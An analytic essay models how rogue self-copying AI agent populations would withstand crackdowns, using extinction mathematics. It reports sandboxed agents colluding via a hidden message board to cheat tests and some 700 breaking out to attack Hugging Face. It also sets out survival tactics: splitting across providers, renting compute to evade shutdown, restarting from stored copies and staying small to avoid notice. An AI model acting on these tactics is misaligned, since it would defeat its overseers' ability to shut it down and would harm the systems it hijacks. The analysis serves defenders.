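The number of suitable servers limits a population that spreads by hacking, while one that rents its servers needs money. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single graphics processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour, so an agent with a processor to itself would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to cover its computing. A population of 100,000 such agents would need $2.4 million to $4.8 million a day. Agents could avoid this cost by using stolen computers or reduce it by sharing processors, so no one can yet give a reliable figure for the carrying capacity.

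*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario based on *AI 2027*, forecasts a first wave of rogue AIs in mid-2026, after a developer releases a sufficiently capable model to the public. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027. In the scenario, governments cannot remove them all without shutting down most data centres, so they concentrate on the most harmful ones. The population keeps growing toward a "saturation" level, which is equivalent to the carrying capacity. A comment under the post puts the maximum at a few million, because the more advanced models are too large for more copies to run.

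The scenario defines rogue AI broadly. About 70% of the 100,000 instances exist to earn money, and most of those send some of it to the people who launched them. Another 20% work in cyberwarfare and start with government resources. The people behind these instances could launch new ones after a loss, as Emotet's operators did, so the population's size would not depend on self-copying alone.

Reports up to mid-October 2026 do not match this forecast. In May, O'Reilly said he knew of no case of a locally run language model copying itself from one computer to another outside a test. Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* on 9 October that AI agents had already broken out of test environments and into other organizations' systems, but that full escape remained hypothetical. Three days later, Anthropic still described autonomous replication by small models as something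 to expect in the coming months.

In the scenario, the population grows exponentially within its first few months, amid public alarm and with government teams tracking it. A population on course for 100,000 agents in November should have left many victims, bills and seized servers by October, and these reports describe nothing like that. A few hidden agents could still have gone unnoticed.

### Many agents, one operator

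The largest known group of agents acting without permission never left its operator's control in this sense. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of new models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate agents from one another and the outside world. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that roughly 1,200 agents had made contact through an unsanctioned message board. According to Redwood's summary of the investigation (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents used the board from 7 to 13 July to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

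The agents got out to the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a software-download service that OpenAI ran for them, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. They reached Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access two days later.

Crawley and Tanaka treat the incident as an example of recruitment, in which a population grows by drawing in agents that are already running. Counted this way, the attack gained about 700 agents within days. But OpenAI had started all of them, so the attack could not grow beyond the number of agents in its tests. The agents also needed OpenAI's computers to keep running. OpenAI hosted both the sandboxes and the download service, so it could have stopped all 1,200 agents by ending the test. For a shutdown of that kind, the agents counted as a population of one, as did the botnets that depended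 on McColo.

OpenAI had an early opportunity to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the test. Hugging Face cut off the agents 16 days later. A single off switch makes a population easy to remove, but only once someone decides to use it.

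Security experts disagree on how much the incident reveals about the agents themselves. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra of Columbia University said the agents had done what OpenAI trained them to do, in sandboxes with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works at a security company and sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed negligence.

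### Could anyone shut them down?

A few months earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust.

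In a progress report that June, METR concluded that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The July incident does not contradict this, because the staff who saw the first warning made no such effort. But METR expected robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so this conclusion may not hold for later models. The companies could also withdraw from the study without explanation and remove information about themselves, although METR said the removals did not affect its conclusions.

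This assessment covers agents on a company's own computers, where the company can inspect everything and switch anything off. According to Air and colleagues, METR described a different threat in 2024, in which agents acquire their own resources and evade shutdown. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, told Gulf News that an agent could rent computing power from another provider, which would not know what it was hosting, and that OpenAI could then no longer turn the agent off.

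In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Anthropic makes a similar argument about its TV boxes, saying that such a population would be hard to stop because it has no central point to shut off. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work technically interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver thought agents spread across many devices might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said nobody yet knows how likely such a population is.

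Much of the disagreement comes from comparing agents that depend on different things:

| Where the agents run | What a new agent needs | Who could stop many agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| On a commercial AI service | An account or a stolen access key | The company that provides the model |
| In a company's own test environment | Contact with agents already running there | That company |
| On rented servers | Money and an account | The cloud provider, if it notices them |
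| On hacked servers | A vulnerable server with suitable processors | No single company |
| Across household devices | Enough vulnerable devices to run one model | No single company |

Agents that rely on a commercial model are the easiest to add, because they don't need powerful hardware or a large file transfer. They are also the easiest to remove together, because the provider can block thousands of accounts in a day. An agent on a hacked server needs rare hardware and may have to copy more than 100 gigabytes, but once running, it needs no outside service.

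Even agents of this second kind can share a dependency. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the previous server. If the site removed the model, existing copies would keep running, but agents that relied on the download could not make new copies.

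## What crackdowns would do to small and large rogue AI populations

Nobody has yet recorded a crackdown on a population of self-copying AI agents, so any estimate of how long such a population would last depends on assumed numbers. The catastrophe model still shows which of those numbers affect the estimate most.

### A 90% crackdown once a year

Every figure in this calculation is an assumption:

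- Crackdowns come at random times, once a year on average.
- Each crackdown removes 90% of the agents running at that moment, so ε is 2.3.
- Between crackdowns, the population doubles at a fixed interval until it reaches its carrying capacity, K.
- The population counts as extinct when it falls to one agent.

Lande's exact solution then gives the following mean times to extinction, T:

| Doubling time | Exponent of K | T at K = 100 (years) | T at K = 1,000 (years) | T at K = 10,000 (years) |
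|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.83 | 520 | 22,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1 month | 0.95 | 33 | 260 | 2,200 |
| 3 months | 0.16 | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 months | none (long-run decline) | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The speed of regrowth affects a population's time to extinction more than its carrying capacity does. A population of 100 agents that doubles every week lasts about 17 times as long as a population of 10,000 that doubles every three months. If agents double every three months, a hundredfold increase in carrying capacity lengthens the time to extinction only about fourfold.

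A crackdown that removes 90% of a population cancels 3.3 doublings. With one such crackdown a year, a population declines in the long run if it takes more than about 110 days to double. A population that doubles every week would decline only if crackdowns came more often than about every 23 days. Tests of self-copying are little help in judging which row of the table is realistic, because nobody has measured how long agents would take to find suitable servers.

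A population that doubles monthly needs 3.3 months to recover from one crackdown. With K = 100, three crackdowns within 3.3 months wipe it out. After any given crackdown, the chance that two more follow within 3.3 months is about one in 31, which is why T is close to 33 years. With K = 10,000, extinction takes five crackdowns within 3.3 months or a longer run, such as six within 6.6 months.

Defenders can create such a cluster deliberately. In this model, three crackdowns in one quarter would eliminate the population of 100, while crackdowns exactly a year apart never would. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives a related example in which shocks are equally likely in every generation whether they persist or alternate, but the two patterns lead to different chances that a population crosses a given size by a deadline.

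The share of agents removed matters at least as much as timing. With monthly doubling and K = 10,000, two 90% crackdowns a year reduce T from 2,200 years to about 60. A single 99% crackdown a year has the same average effect on the logarithm of population size but reduces T to about 11 years.

Weaker crackdowns achieve very little. If agents double every three months and each crackdown removes half of them, a population of 100 lasts more than a million years in the model, compared with seven years if each crackdown removes 90%. A 50% reduction is roughly the largest drop in attacks recorded after the first wave of booter seizures.

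A mean of 33 years is too long for an authority that wants the agents gone soon. With monthly doubling, the population of 100 has about a 26% chance of dying out within ten years, and the population of 10,000 has about a 0.5% chance. Ten crackdowns that each remove 90% of the agents would therefore most likely fail to eradicate either population.

### How much protection each population loses

To compare crackdowns with steady losses, we need a model that includes demographic noise, which Lande's catastrophe model leaves out. Suppose an agent lasts ten days on average and adds two others in that time, so a small population grows by 10% a day and doubles in about a week.

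In the stochastic logistic model, a population of these agents with room for 100 would last about 5 × 10¹⁴ years without crackdowns. If authorities steadily removed about 0.6% of the agents a day, enough to eliminate 90% in a year if no new ones appeared, the population would still last roughly two trillion years.

If the same losses come as yearly crackdowns instead, T is at most 170 years, because each crackdown has about a 0.6% chance of wiping out the population, as in the earlier example of evenly spaced cuts. Pairs of crackdowns a few weeks apart shorten T to a few decades, by a rough estimate. Crawley and Tanaka's model includes only steady losses, so it would leave out almost all of this danger even if it included chance deaths and a carrying capacity.

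The next table compares populations of different sizes.

| K | T without crackdowns (years) | T with yearly crackdowns, at most (years) | T shrinks by a factor of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56 | 2.8 | 20 |
| 50 | 3.3 million | 13 | 250,000 |
| 100 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 170 | 3 trillion |
| 10,000 | more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰ | 1.2 million | more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |

The upper limits for the three smaller populations include only extinctions that follow a single crackdown. The limit for 10,000 agents is Lande's figure from the first table, which includes only extinctions caused by clusters of crackdowns. The true time to extinction in every row is therefore shorter than the limit.

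Crackdowns make every population die out sooner, but large ones lose the most protection. A population of 20 has less to lose because individual accidents already put it at risk. A population of 10,000 loses nearly all the protection its size would provide in theory, but it still lasts much longer than the others.

The change from steady losses to yearly crackdowns matters most for populations of roughly 50 to a few hundred agents. Under steady losses, individual accidents would almost never eliminate populations of this size, but yearly crackdowns eliminate those near the bottom of the range within years or decades. For 10,000 agents that double weekly, such crackdowns shorten the time to extinction, but it remains far too long to be useful.

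A large population would give more protection if agents had to cooperate to spread. In Crawley and Tanaka's example in which all agents share one attempt, a population below a critical size of 463 tends to shrink. A 90% crackdown would push any population of fewer than about 4,600 agents below that size, after which the population would tend to keep shrinking without a second one. Two such crackdowns in quick succession would do the same to a population of up to 46,000. A few thousand cooperating agents could therefore be as vulnerable as a few dozen independent ones, although the critical size is based on very little data.

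### When one decision stops every agent

Complete shutdowns, like the total shocks described earlier, limit T however large K is. If one comes every 20 years on average, in addition to the yearly 90% crackdowns, T falls sharply. With monthly doubling, it drops from 33 years to about 12 for K = 100, and from 2,200 years to just under 20 for K = 10,000.

Two commercial models were completely shut down in this way in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June, and the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,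 reports that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic understood that officials issued the order because they were worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and it argued that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could find too. The order had nothing to do with rogue agents, but any population of agents that could run only on Fable 5 would have stopped that evening, whatever its size.

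When a model goes offline, its agents stop working but can survive, because their instructions, memory and supporting software usually sit on a separate computer. The damage depends on how many of these idle agents are lost before the model returns. If they keep disappearing at the assumed rate, with an average lifetime of ten days, and cannot add others, about 15% are left after 19 days, so the interruption does about as much harm as a crackdown that removes 85% of the population. If nobody finds and deletes the idle agents, nearly all of them resume work when the model returns.

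Agents that can switch to another model lose much less. The number of models an agent can use therefore matters more than the number of agents. Botnets that relied on a single hosting company, McColo, were similarly vulnerable. An agent built around the strongest available model may still do badly on a weaker one, so switching could save it from extinction but slow its growth.

### A change of terms for OpenClaw

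One milder shock hit OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into an agent able to work around the clock on its owner's computer. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under another name. By April 2026, more than 135,000 copies were running, according to an estimate in The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

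Many owners ran their agents on a flat-rate subscription to Anthropic's Claude. On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting these subscriptions cover OpenClaw. Anthropic told customers in an e-mail, quoted in The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026), that the rule applied to all outside agent software and would soon extend to other programs.

The company's reason was a shortage of computing capacity. The Next Web reports that one OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's standard prices, while the most expensive affected subscription cost $200 a month. Steinberger, who had joined Anthropic's rival OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's features and then locking out open-source software.

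According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026), Anthropic probably handled the bulk of OpenClaw's traffic. One company's decision therefore affected a large share of these agents at once, a day after its public announcement. Adding more agents of the same kind would not have protected any of them.

It was much less severe than a shutdown, because it ended only one way of paying. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains that users could still run the same Claude models through OpenClaw if they paid for what they used. The Next Web reports that some users faced costs 10 to 50 times as high as before. None of these reports gives the number of agents that stopped, so they don't show whether the loss was closer to 5% or 90%.

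Owners who didn't want to pay had other options from the start. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), published a week before the rule took effect, offered two ways to keep an agent running with an openly available model. Owners could use a hosting service, which was faster, or run the model on their own hardware. *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw*, a page from OpenRouter, which gives access to many models, describes the switch as a change to the agent's settings. According to Steinberger, OpenAI and some Chinese companies also continued to support OpenClaw.

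In May, Anthropic reversed course and announced that subscribers could use outside agents again, with a separate monthly credit. VentureBeat (2026) reported that the credit ranged from $20 to $200 depending on the subscription, and that usage was charged at standard prices. Customers reacted angrily. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that OpenAI took the opportunity to offer new business customers two free months of its coding agent.

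The credit system was due to start in June, but Anthropic paused it. *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (Anthropic, 2026) confirmed on 15 June that outside applications still drew on subscription limits, so the old way of paying had reopened no more than about ten weeks after it closed.

A price increase might affect rogue agents differently. OpenClaw agents had owners who could pay more, change the settings or complain, while a rogue agent would have to find a new model and a way to pay for it by itself. But a higher price would have little effect on an agent that uses a stolen access key, because the bill goes to the key's owner. Anthropic was trying to limit costs. A provider that wanted to eliminate a group of agents could also close their accounts and refuse their payments.

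The case is therefore better evidence of how many agents one provider can reach than of how many it could remove. It also suggests that crackdowns have a cost the catastrophe model leaves out. If rogue agents use the same software as paying customers, a provider that blocks everyone using it loses business to competitors. Blocking only suspicious accounts would cost the provider less but probably miss more rogue agents.

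### Agents on several providers

The yearly crackdowns in the first table hit the whole population. Agents spread across several providers would share fewer shocks. Suppose a population is split evenly between two providers, and each removes 90% of the agents it hosts once a year on average, independently of the other. Suppose also that the survivors spread out evenly again before the next crackdown.

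Once split, the population faces two crackdowns a year, but each removes only 45% of the total. The average logarithmic loss falls from 2.3 to 1.2 a year. With a doubling time of three months, the exponent rises from 0.16 to 2.5, and T for K = 100 rises from seven years to more than 40,000, although individual accidents would shorten this. Splitting the population helps far more than making it 100 times larger, for the same reason that Goodman recommended several reserves with transfers between them.

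This is a strong objection to treating a rogue population as a single target, but it holds only if the providers act independently and the agents can move between them to even out their losses. If both providers act in the same week, perhaps because they share information about an attack, the population again loses 90% at once. A government can also order several companies to act on the same day. Cooperation between providers could therefore matter more than how thorough each one is.

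### Restarts from stored copies

A rogue population can return after its last agent has stopped, as Emotet did when its operators and their partners rebuilt it. Someone may have kept a copy of the software, or a developer may release a new model that starts to spread. T is then the length of one episode, and the time between episodes matters just as much.

The population of 100 agents that doubles every three months lasts seven years. If a new population starts an average of two years after each extinction, rogue agents are present about 78% of the time. If finding stored copies and arresting the people who keep them lengthens the average gap to eight years, the figure drops to 46%.

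Restarts make hardly any difference to populations that already last thousands of years. They matter most for small, short-lived populations, which are the ones crackdowns can eliminate. Anyone can keep a copy of a model whose weights are free to download, so for such models a long gap before a restart may be impossible to enforce.

### Survivors that are harder to remove

The model assumes that every crackdown removes the same share of agents. This is reasonable if the survivors escaped by luck. If they survived because of how they were set up, and the agents they add have the same setup, later crackdowns will remove a smaller share.

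Suppose 1% of agents run in a way that a provider's crackdown cannot reach, for example on hacked servers with a downloaded model. The crackdown removes 90% of the others, and both groups then grow back at the same rate. Four crackdowns in a row would remove these shares of the population:

- 89% in the first
- 82% in the second
- 45% in the third
- 8% in the fourth

By then, nearly all the agents are ones the provider cannot reach. The second wave of booter seizures may have achieved less than the first for a similar reason.

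Agents that resist crackdowns by running on hacked servers could spread much more slowly than those that only need an access key. Crackdowns would then leave a slower-growing population, which might be easier to contain with other defences. Whether repeated crackdowns help or harm in the long run depends on this difference in growth, which nobody has measured.

### Defenders who respond to numbers

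In the catastrophe model, crackdowns are equally frequent at every population size, but a large population actually has more victims and triggers more alarms. Crawley and Tanaka suggest that losses could rise with population size, which would account for this if it applied to how often crackdowns happen as well as to steady losses.

Crackdowns could reverse the advantage of large numbers if larger populations attract more of them. Suppose agents double every three months and each crackdown destroys 90% of them. A population of 10,000 that attracts a crackdown every year, on average, lasts about 30 years. If a population that never exceeds 100 attracts one only every ten years, Lande's solution gives it about 3,100 years. Individual accidents would shorten this considerably, but a small population that goes unnoticed could still outlast a large one that is widely hunted.

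The same response could also save a large population. If a first crackdown cuts 10,000 agents to 1,000 and the alarms stop, defenders may turn to other work when another strike would do the most damage. OpenAI's staff left its agents running after an early warning in June 2026, so attention can lapse even while a population is active. Defenders who keep searching after the numbers drop would deliberately create the clusters of shocks that otherwise happen only by chance.
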